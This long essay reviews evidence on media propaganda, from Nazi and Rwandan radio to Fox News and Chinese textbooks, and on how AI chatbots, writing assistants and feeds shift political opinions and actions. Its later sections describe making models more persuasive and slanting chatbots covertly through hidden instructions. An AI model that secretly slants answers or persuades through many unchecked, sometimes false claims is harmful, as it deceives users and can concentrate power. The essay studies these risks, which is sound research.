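In Germany, support for the Nazis grew more slowly in places with radio reception while the democratic government was broadcasting political news that favoured its own side. The effect was far too small to stop the party, whose share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the stations began to broadcast in his favour, and by the election on 5 March access to radio was already helping the Nazis. It later helped them recruit party members, and once they were firmly in power,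 their broadcasts led ordinary citizens to denounce more Jews to the authorities.

The reversal is the most convincing part of the study, because if the areas with good reception had simply been more liberal, they should still have been so in March. The main doubt is that much else changed in those five weeks. After the Reichstag fire on 27 February, the government arrested communists and shut opposition newspapers, and Nazi stormtroopers attacked opponents in the streets. If the terror was worse where reception was better, some of the effect attributed to radio was really due to the terror. Closing the newspapers also left people with fewer ways to check what they heard, so the same broadcasts might have had less effect in a freer country.

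### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

In 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority led a campaign to exterminate the Tutsi minority that killed at least 500,000 Tutsis. Members of their movement had set up a popular radio station, RTLM, the year before. It called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to kill them. It also told Hutus that the government would not punish them for taking part, and warned that anyone who refused would count as an accomplice of the enemy. The threat was credible because militias and the army killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the campaign.

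Yanagizawa-Drott compared 1,065 Rwandan villages where reception of the station varied because of the hills. He measured participation in the genocide by the number of people local courts later prosecuted. His estimates imply that a village with 100 prosecutions and no reception would have had between 162 and 169 with complete reception. He attributes about 51,000 perpetrators nationwide, roughly 10% of the total, to the station.

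Many of those 51,000 may never have heard the broadcasts. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that about 6,000 people joined militias because of RTLM reception in their own village and 16,000 because of reception in nearby villages. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that RTLM persuaded a few influential local men, who then recruited others in person.

Prosecutions are an imperfect record of killing, since a village where few witnesses survived might have had few trials. Yanagizawa-Drott therefore checked his result against a household survey, and found that more of the surveyed women's children had died where RTLM's signal was better. He found no similar effect for the state station, Radio Rwanda, whose broadcasts were much less extreme. People trusted RTLM partly because it told them things they wanted to know. On the morning after the president's assassination, RTLM reportedly gave the news while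 Radio Rwanda played only classical music.

Gordon Danning challenges the study in *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that 'hate speech' causes violence*, published by the American free-speech organisation FIRE. He points out that reception is not the same as listening. Rwandans often listened in groups, and one militia member sat on his shop roof every morning to catch the signal, then climbed down to tell people what he had heard. Danning also found that knowing a village's reception hardly improved predictions of how much violence it had.

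The point about listening is correct, but random errors of that kind usually make an effect look smaller than it is. The prediction test also weakens the estimate less than it seems to, because even if a station caused a tenth of the violence, a village's population and region could predict the violence almost as well without any information about radio. The criticism is still a good reason not to treat 51,000 as a precise count. In *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence* (2007), Scott Straus, who interviewed perpetrators, rejects the common belief that RTLM was a primary cause of the genocide and finds that the station's effects depended on other conditions. This is compatible with a 10% effect, which would leave nine-tenths of the participation to other causes.

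### New textbooks in Chinese schools

Schoolbooks influence opinion more slowly than radio, but pupils can't avoid them. Between 2004 and 2010, China's provinces introduced a new high-school curriculum that the government designed partly to shape pupils' political views. *Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used the provinces' different starting years as a natural experiment.

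In a hypothetical example, 50% of the last year group to use the old books in one province trust officials, compared with 58% of the first group to use the new ones. In another province, where both year groups used the old books, trust rises from 50% to 53%. Something other than the books probably added 3 points in both provinces, which would leave 5 of the first province's 8 points to attribute to the new books.

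Cantoni and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University. Those who had studied the new curriculum had a more favourable view of how China is governed and were more sceptical of free markets. The curriculum often changed attitudes in the direction the government wanted, but the evidence that it changed behaviour was mixed.

Peking University is among the most selective in China, and its students had to master the textbooks to get in, so they may have been unusually good at remembering the official answer when surveyed. But a government benefits even from people who only repeat the official answer, because their neighbours can't tell who believes it.

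### Owners who kept their audiences

Silvio Berlusconi's Italian television network, Mediaset, spread in the early 1980s, reaching some towns years before others. At first it showed almost nothing but light entertainment. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019) found that when Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, his new party did about one percentage point better in the towns with early access, and that this advantage lasted for five elections.

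The early programmes could hardly have campaigned for a party that did not yet exist. The effect was strongest among people who had been very young or fairly old when the network arrived, the two groups that watched the most television. Those who had watched as children did worse on cognitive tests as adults and were less involved in civic life, and the researchers think this made them more open to Berlusconi's populist language. Many of the older viewers were still watching when the network introduced slanted news. These explanations are less certain than the difference in votes, since a decade passed between the first programmes and the election. But an owner can evidently build an audience without a political plan and find a political use for it later.

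Local cable companies in the United States put the conservative channel Fox News at different channel numbers, and viewers are more likely to stop at low numbers. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, used this as a natural experiment. They estimated that where a lower channel number led people to watch Fox News for another two and a half minutes a week, the Republican share of their vote rose by 0.3 percentage points.

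Martin and Yurukoglu then modelled how people choose news they agree with and how watching it changes their views. According to the model, the Republican share of the presidential vote would have been 0.46 points lower without Fox News in 2000, 3.59 points lower in 2004 and 6.34 points lower in 2008. George W. Bush won the popular vote in 2004 by only 2.4 points. These larger numbers depend heavily on the model, because channel positions changed viewing by minutes, which is not direct evidence of what would happen if the channel disappeared. The smaller estimate is more secure, and Fox News had that effect even though every viewer could easily have watched a rival. An audience that likes a slanted source may stay with it, so easy access to rivals is not enough to cancel the slant.

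### Audiences that resisted and audiences that did not look

Access to an independent television channel made a large difference in Russia's 1999 parliamentary election. NTV was the only national channel independent of the government, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, compared areas with and without its signal. They estimate that NTV reduced the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points, and lowered turnout by 3.8 points.

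The main doubt is that areas with a signal were more urban and so may already have differed politically. The researchers adjusted for such differences. They also used a survey that had asked people a month before the election how they intended to vote, and found that among people with the same initial intentions, those who watched NTV became more likely to vote for the opposition. NTV belonged to the businessman Vladimir Gusinsky and favoured the government's opponents. In 2001 the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took it over, which is roughly what Besley and Prat's model of media capture would predict when a single outlet can do a government so much harm.

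People can also resist propaganda without a rival station. Adena and colleagues found that Nazi radio did most to encourage denunciations of Jews in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, and discouraged them where anti-Semitism had historically been low. Perhaps listeners in those places found the broadcasts repellent, or became more aware of the danger to their neighbours. The evidence for the pattern is stronger than the evidence for its cause, because nobody could ask those listeners at the time.

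An experiment in China shows that access to uncensored information may matter little if people don't look for it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave randomly chosen university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed their full sample of about 1,800 students for 18 months. About half of the students who received access never used it, and hardly any of the others spent time on foreign news sites.

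Chen and Yang then encouraged some of the students to read foreign news, partly by paying them for correct answers to quizzes about it. These students kept reading after the payments stopped. They learned more about events that the government censored, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about China's economy. They passed a little of this on to their roommates. The students attended elite universities, and most of the political changes were in the opinions and intentions they reported. Less educated people might have been even less interested in foreign news, or more surprised by it.

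Someone who receives slanted answers from a chatbot may be in a similar position to the students before the quizzes. If she doesn't know anything is missing, she has little reason to try a rival chatbot. A government that wants to keep most people uninformed may only have to make the alternative slightly inconvenient, without stopping the few who insist on finding it.

### Ruling by managing information

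Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman think a newer kind of dictator has become common, one who rules by persuading the public that he is competent. He holds elections, allows a few critical newspapers that most people don't read, and uses violence sparingly and out of sight. In *Informational Autocrats* (2019) and their book *Spin Dictators* (2022), they contrast these methods with those of Stalin and Mao, who relied on mass terror and imposed an ideology on everyone.

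In their model, citizens can't directly observe whether the ruler is competent, so they judge by their living standards and what the media tell them. A small informed group, which includes journalists and other educated people, knows more and could tell everyone else. An incompetent ruler can buy that group's silence or censor it, then spend what is left on propaganda. Open terror works against him, because citizens will reasonably wonder why a competent leader would need it. Censorship has the same drawback if people notice it, so he does best when they think the media are free.

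Among dictators who took power in the 1970s, Guriev and Treisman classified about 60% as ruling mainly by fear and 13% as ruling mainly by spin. Among those who took power in the 2000s, the shares were under 10% and 53%. These figures depend on the cutoffs they chose, such as the maximum number of political killings a year for a ruler to count as ruling by spin. Rulers can also change their methods. Vladimir Putin ruled mainly by spin in his early years in power, but Russia has relied much more openly on repression since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

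Alberto Fujimori's Peru is one of the clearest examples of a government bribing media owners, partly because his intelligence chief kept records of the bribes. McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, found that the owner of a television channel typically received about a hundred times as much as a judge or a politician. Fujimori's government evidently considered television the most dangerous check on its power. But it did not bribe one small cable channel. In 2000 that channel broadcast a video of the intelligence chief bribing a congressman, and the government soon collapsed.

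If Guriev and Treisman are right, AI would help such a ruler most with the informed group. This group grows and costs more to silence as more people become educated, which is one reason Guriev and Treisman expect economic development to make this kind of rule harder to sustain. A chatbot that most people trust could explain away a journalist's report to each reader who asked about it, so the ruler would not have to pay the journalist to keep quiet. Poor living standards would still be a problem for him, because a chatbot can't easily convince people that they can afford meat when they can't, though it might convince them that foreigners are to blame. AI could also make surveillance and repression cheaper, and a ruler with a reliable robot police force might go back to ruling by fear.

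### From broadcasts to conversations

A group that controlled a widely used AI system could reasonably expect some political influence from it, because radio, television and schoolbooks all changed attitudes or votes, in democracies as well as dictatorships. But the measured effects can't be added up or transferred to AI. Comparing Rwandan villages with and without a radio signal shows what one more station did in 1994, while an AI intermediary might replace several sources at once. It might summarise the news, answer schoolchildren's questions and choose which videos people watch, and some of what it learned in training could come from state media. An elite that controlled it could therefore have more influence than any of these studies suggests. But in a country with many independent sources, an AI system might well have less influence than radio had in rural Rwanda, where radio was most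 people's only source of news.

Because Nazi radio sent the same message to every town, it encouraged denunciations in some towns and discouraged them in others. A chatbot could leave out whatever would put a particular listener off. It could also answer his objections, which no earlier mass medium could do.

If Yanagizawa-Drott's estimates are right, RTLM gained most of its militia recruits through contacts between villages, and probably through men who argued with their neighbours face to face. An AI system could both broadcast and hold those conversations, without having to find local men willing to help. But it would lack some of the power those men had. A militia leader at the door could threaten a man who hesitated, offer him a share of the loot and show him how many others had already joined. A chatbot could tell him that many had joined, but he might be able to see that this was false.

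## Experiments in which AI argues openly for a position

Researchers can now measure how well a chatbot persuades people one at a time, on subjects much milder than those in Rwanda. They instruct it to argue for or against a policy, or for a candidate, then let it talk to thousands of people and measure how far their opinions move. The chatbot argues openly for its side, so these experiments provide little evidence about the effects of undisclosed slant.

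### Contests with debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI models with that of people who argue competitively or professionally. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which AI models or humans tried to persuade 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations. The team registered their methods in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

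In the three experiments on political attitudes, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 (none) to 100 (complete). They then exchanged typed messages, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI or a person who argued for the policy, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

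The persuasion effect is the difference between the two groups' average attitudes afterwards, in percentage points. If both groups start at 50, and one ends at 64 while the comparison group ends at 51, the effect is 13 points. The same average could come from many people moving slightly or a few moving a long way, so a 13-point effect doesn't mean that 13% of people changed sides.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
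|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The skilled humans included tournament winners from the top tenth of 1,154 entrants. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations on the job.

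Hackenburg and colleagues found no individual person who reliably matched the AI. They estimated the best debater's effect at 9.9 points, 4 points less than the AI's. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. Some of these participants were probably near the middle of the scale and might have switched sides anyway, so the gap between AI and humans is more informative than the 48%.

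### Why the AI won

The researchers next gave 43 of the debaters a chance to learn from the AI that had beaten them. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters could practise against it, read its instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person. They could also stop at any point in an old transcript and see what the AI would have written there. They came back writing longer messages with about half as many facts again, but they were only 1 point more persuasive, which could easily be chance. AI still led them by 4.1 points. (The debaters' deficit before coaching was 6.0 points on the same basis, which uses each experiment's own AI results. The table pools them.)

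Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages worked much better. It had been answering in under a second with messages averaging 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made it write messages of about 55 words and wait 92 seconds before sending them, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The likely explanation is the volume of information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Participants also rated the restricted AI's arguments as weaker and said they learned less from it, while their enjoyment of the conversation fell only about half as much as these ratings did. Across all groups of humans and versions of the AI, those that made more claims were consistently more persuasive.

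The number of claims can't fully explain the results, though. The reported gains from coaching imply that the coached debaters made only about five claims per conversation, yet they tied with an AI that made twelve. Perhaps they chose or explained their facts better. The experiment also changed speed and length together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. How much participants suspected the other side of making things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

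This mechanism may limit what a superintelligence could add. An AI that already answers in under a second would gain almost nothing by answering faster, because people take longer than that to read the answer. A more capable system would have to find better claims rather than more claims, or talk to people more often. Nobody knows how much improvement is possible in those ways, and experiments on present models can't settle the question.

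### Bigger models and better-trained ones

If persuasive power grew quickly with a model's size, whoever owned the most computing power could out-argue everyone else. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested whether it does, using 19 language models of very different sizes, 707 political issues and 76,977 British adults.

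Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in pretraining compute added about 1.6 points to the persuasion effect, so a hundredfold increase would add about 3.2. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were the same size but had different post-training differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a second model on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and the second model picked one to send. This raised the effect of a small open model (many of this size run on a laptop) from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the older version of GPT-4o.

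A narrow elite's advantage in persuasion might come from data, since owning the most chips would not by itself make it uniquely persuasive. Training the second model requires measuring people's opinions before and after thousands of conversations, which a company whose chatbot talks to a billion people could do far more easily than a university. The UK AI Security Institute is withholding nearly all the transcripts from the contest with the debaters, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

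Formal models of persuasion suggest that a gatekeeper gains by tailoring its message to each listener. In these experiments, tailoring never added more than 1 point. But the AI had only a participant's starting opinion, her reasons for it and, in some versions, nine facts such as her age and party. A chatbot that someone has confided in for two years would have much more information about that person.

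The researchers' instructions to the model mattered more. When they told it to concentrate on facts and evidence, its effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw them out with sympathetic questions as some canvassers do, was less effective than telling it only to be persuasive.

Changes that made the AI more persuasive often made it less accurate. Instructing the newer GPT-4o to use facts cut the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features they had tested would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. They also estimated that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% in the experiments.

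False claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, not what makes the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An elite could therefore shift public opinion with true but one-sided statements.

### Voters and their candidates

People tend to hold firmer opinions about presidential candidates than about the details of public policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could also change opinions about candidates. According to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the research, more than 5,800 people took part before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each had one conversation with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

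In the American experiment, 2,306 people knowingly chatted with an AI for about six minutes. When the conversations were about policy, the chatbots arguing for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters nearly 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and those arguing for Trump moved Harris's supporters 2.3 points towards him, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. The larger shift was about four times the typical effect of television advertisements in recent presidential elections.

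*Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) reports that about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland switched to supporting the candidate the chatbot argued for, compared with one in 25 in the United States. The researchers also tested a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where the shift reached double digits, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai. Views on psychedelics may have been easier to change because few people have spent years defending them. If so, an elite would find AI most useful on questions the public had hardly considered, such as how to regulate AI companies.

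Chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing ones. Vargiu and Nai, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), suggest that persuasion can exploit gaps in what a model knows, even when it is told to be truthful. However, an AI tool did the fact-checking, and it might share some of the chatbots' leanings.

### Getting people to act

An elite may care more about what people do than about what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which chatbots asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates. A conversation of about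 seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

The chatbots that changed opinions most differed from those that collected the most signatures. Telling a chatbot to supply information about the issue worked well for changing attitudes but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a chatbot that could mix all the strategies, including helping people plan when to act and asking for small commitments first. Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters.

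So an elite with a sympathetic minority might use AI to get that minority to act, without persuading anyone else. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries little risk. Nobody has shown that a chatbot can get people to join an illegal demonstration or persuade a soldier to ignore an order.

In the fourth experiment in the contest with human experts, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Their human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a chat about something else, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and a conversation with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI had instructions to describe the concrete results of a donation, which suggests that information can also move people to act if it is about what their action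 will achieve. People may give away a pound they have just received more readily than their savings.

### How quickly the effects fade

Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with some participants in their 2025 research a month later and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports that about a third of the effect remained after a month in the election experiments.

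In a longer follow-up to the contest with human experts, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

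An effect of 1.9 points most of a year after a single conversation is still surprising, and it is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. But it is far too small to show that one conversation with an AI permanently changes people's views. A campaign could time its conversations for the last week before a vote, but an elite that wanted lasting support would have to keep renewing the effect. That would be easier for a company whose chatbot people use every day. Researchers haven't yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, or whether people get used to them and stop listening.

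### Who would gain from persuasive AI

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which AI that out-argues experts could concentrate power. In one, influence goes to whoever can get and use the best systems, most likely the corporations, campaigns and governments that already have the most money. They could replace their professional persuaders with AI and reach far more people.

In the other case, everyone can use the best systems, and the power goes to the companies that build them. For example, landlords and tenants might both hire the same AI to campaign about a rent cap. If its developer has trained it to argue well against price controls and to refuse to argue for them, the landlords have an advantage that the tenants can't buy.

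The experiments give more support to the second route. A small open model came close to a leading closed one after some extra training, so rich users may not keep a large lead in persuasion for long. The developer's influence depends on how many people rely on its models and whether they can easily switch to another, rather than on such a lead.

The researchers also describe two ways the same technology could spread power. Cheap persuasion could help a small charity or a group of local activists compete with rivals that can afford large staffs. And since the AI persuades mostly by supplying information, people could end up better informed, if the information is true and they can absorb it. The AI's claims should be compared with what people would otherwise have read, and much political advertising is also selective or misleading. But the experiments suggest that listeners can't tell true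 claims from false ones. If so, people are less likely to end up better informed, because the accuracy of what they learn would depend on the company that trains the model.

### Outside the laboratory

Participants in these experiments had agreed to be paid to argue about politics with a chatbot for a quarter of an hour, which rarely happens in ordinary life, and most kept reading. The contest with experts also favoured the AI in some ways. The humans could not paste in prepared answers or type while they waited for a reply. They were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, and a friend might be more persuasive than either a debater or an AI.

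American campaigns tried AI conversations on a large scale in 2026, but most of the voters they contacted ignored them. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts and got about 400 people, or 1.7%, into a conversation. Before a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, a group supporting Chris Taylor used an AI assistant to text more than 1.1 million voters it considered undecided. Just over 10,000, or about 1%, responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio.

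Companies that sell the service give more encouraging figures. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at one of them, Vector Political, says that 5% to 10% of people reply. But he also says the firm has sent 2.5 million messages and had at most 30,000 conversations, or roughly one for every 80 messages. The gap may arise because the firm texts each voter several times or counts very short replies. He told CBS News that 10% to 20% of those who reply keep talking for at least an hour. Those voters have longer conversations than anyone in the laboratory experiments, but they are probably unusual, and none of these figures measures whether anyone's vote changed.

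Campaigns must pay to find people willing to listen, which removes much of AI's advantage. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) used simulations to estimate that AI conversations would cost a campaign $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is useful but would not transform an election.

Field trials with a randomly chosen comparison group would give a better answer than laboratory experiments. In one large trial without AI, Kousser and colleagues sent videos, texts, television advertisements and postcards about election safeguards to about half of 148,000 conservative voters around Houston who were likely to distrust elections. The campaign didn't increase their trust, according to Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*, which shows why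 laboratory results need checking in the field. However, the campaign didn't include conversations, and in the 2025 *Science* experiments, a chat with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

A trial planned for Brazil's October 2026 elections comes closer to the conditions that matter. *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (University of Virginia, 2026) proposes having an AI talk over WhatsApp with people who doubt the electoral system. However, the trial would test whether AI can restore confidence in elections, and promoting a party may be easier or harder than that.

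Participants in these experiments also heard from only one side's chatbot. A Harris supporter who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot did not then hear a pro-Harris chatbot rebut its arguments. In a real campaign both sides could use AI, and much of the effect might cancel out. But if one group controlled all the popular chatbots in a country, conditions would be closer to those in the experiments, because no popular chatbot would argue the other side.

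Such a group also wouldn't have to text strangers. A campaign has to interrupt people, while the tenant who asks a chatbot about the rent cap has started the conversation herself. She probably wants a short answer rather than a 14-minute debate, so each exchange might shift her opinion much less than in these experiments, though she may come back with more questions.

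## Experiments in which an assistant or feed is slanted unannounced

A person who knows a chatbot is arguing for a policy can discount what it tells her, as she would with a salesman. A tenant who asks a chatbot how a rent cap works expects help. If the operator has secretly told it to stress the risk that a cap will reduce the housing supply, she has no reason to be on her guard, and she may later believe she formed her own opinion. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* that people often regard chatbots as neutral. A slanted chatbot may not need AI's advantage over human persuaders, because the user doesn't know there is anything to argue against.

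To measure this kind of influence, researchers usually have to mislead participants for a few minutes about the chatbot or writing tool they are using.

### Chatbots that helped with a budget

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, did two tasks with a chatbot's help. A hidden instruction attached to every message made the chatbot liberal, conservative or neutral. This works much like a slanted system prompt and takes as little effort.

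In one task, each participant played a mayor dividing leftover money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They showed the chatbot their first division, discussed it and then made a final one. Democrats who had the conservative chatbot took 5.7% of the budget away from education and 2.7% from welfare, and gave it to veterans and public safety. Republicans who had the liberal chatbot took 6.6% away from public safety and gave most of it to education and welfare. Compared with the neutral group, some of the smaller changes could be due to chance, but the changes in education were clear for both parties.

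Nearly half the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget, so it often didn't have to raise the subject. All three versions used much the same persuasive techniques, but the conservative one emphasised citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one emphasised a fairer society.

The other task covered policies few people know much about, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Four in five participants began by asking what the policy was. On policies that conservatives usually support, Democrats moved towards whichever side their chatbot favoured. On policies that liberals usually support, the conservative chatbot reduced support in both parties. The liberal chatbot had no more effect on support for these policies than the neutral one, which also moved people in a liberal direction. Even a chatbot with no instruction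 to take sides can therefore change opinions about an unfamiliar policy, so it is hard to recognise a deliberate slant from its effects alone.

Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, tested whether a chatbot can sway people through framing alone, without false or one-sided facts. Three chatbots gave people the same accurate information about American defence spending. One was neutral, while the other two appealed to financial prudence, one to favour cuts and the other to favour an increase. Participants rated their preferred level of spending from 1 to 8 before and after. The average fell by 0.44 points with the chatbot that favoured cuts and by 0.25 with the neutral one, and rose by 0.18 with the chatbot that favoured an increase. Only the chatbot that favoured an increase had a clearly different effect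 from the neutral one.

The experiment doesn't prove that framing works by itself, because the hidden instructions also told both slanted chatbots to be persuasive. The researchers could analyse only 336 of the 514 people they recruited, since the others dropped out or sent too few messages. They also report that an appeal to the wrong values can backfire, but a difference of three people is too small to establish this. Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot that argued for cuts, 12 ended up favouring an increase, compared with 9 of the 35 who talked to the neutral one.

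### Writing with a slanted assistant

A writing assistant that suggests how to finish sentences can influence people who have asked it nothing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others saw a suggested continuation whenever they paused, and could accept it word by word. Hidden instructions made the suggestions favour one side.

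People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue for it as people who wrote alone, and an assistant that opposed social media had a similar effect in the other direction. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. Yet in a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

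The experiment had no neutral assistant, so some of the difference might come from having any help at all. That can't be the main explanation, because the two assistants moved people in opposite directions.

Some of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, later repeated the experiment with more serious subjects. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the first of two experiments involved 1,485 people and was about standardised tests in schools. Suggestions in favour of the tests moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Another group read the same arguments as a list before writing, which had a weaker effect, so the information alone doesn't explain the shift.

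Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested words. These users probably tended to disagree with the suggestions, since Jakesch and colleagues found that participants accepted fewer suggestions that contradicted their views. If so, they started further from the assistant's position than most users, which makes their shift more striking.

In the second experiment, the team asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who wrote with a slanted assistant shifted towards the position it favoured, while the opinions of those who wrote alone did not.

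Nobody has yet established why this happens. People may infer what they think from what they have just written, adjust their opinions to avoid feeling inconsistent, or find the assistant's arguments easier to remember. The influence can also reach people who don't use the assistant. If the tenant uses a slanted assistant to write to her councillor, the councillor receives a tenant's letter containing some of the landlords' arguments and has no reason to suspect that anyone else influenced it.

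### Search results and social media feeds

A company can also influence opinion by ranking what others have written. In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported that undecided voters who used a mock search engine tended to move towards the candidate its top results favoured. Search engines then mostly returned lists of links, so a suspicious voter could scroll down to other results. An AI that answers with a single summary gives voters less to compare.

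The results of experiments on social media feeds seem to conflict. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic feeds to feeds that showed the newest posts first. These users saw quite different political content and engaged less with the platforms, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suspected that an algorithm might affect people when they start using it, and that the effect might last after they stop.

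In the summer of 2023, researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users of Musk's platform X to either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the experiment.

| | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
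| Called criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | 20% | 25% | 23% | 22% |
| Held an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president | 33% | 41% | 41% | 40% |
| Followed any conservative account | 8% | 12% | 10% | 10% |

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right, but switching it off had no detectable effect. Three times as many people were in the switching-off half of the experiment, so a small sample can't explain the lack of a detectable effect there. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted those of traditional news organisations. People who switched to it started following conservative activists, and those who later turned it off kept following them and so still saw their posts. An experiment like Meta's, which only switched algorithms off, could miss influence that persists after the algorithm is turned off.

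This doesn't prove that Facebook's algorithm had changed anyone's politics, since the platforms differ. The effects on X were also small. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* puts them at 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, or about a tenth of the typical spread in people's answers. Nobody's party loyalty detectably changed. According to University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, the researchers suggest that opinions on current issues change faster than deeper political identities. The experiment also doesn't show that anyone at X intended the slant. Earlier research had found the algorithm favouring right-wing content years before Musk bought the company.

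In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to identify posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For a week, a browser extension moved such posts down in some participants' feeds and added extra ones to others'. Of the 1,256 people who completed the experiment, those who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale of 0 to 100, than a comparison group. Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder, although the extension had added only about 11 posts a day.

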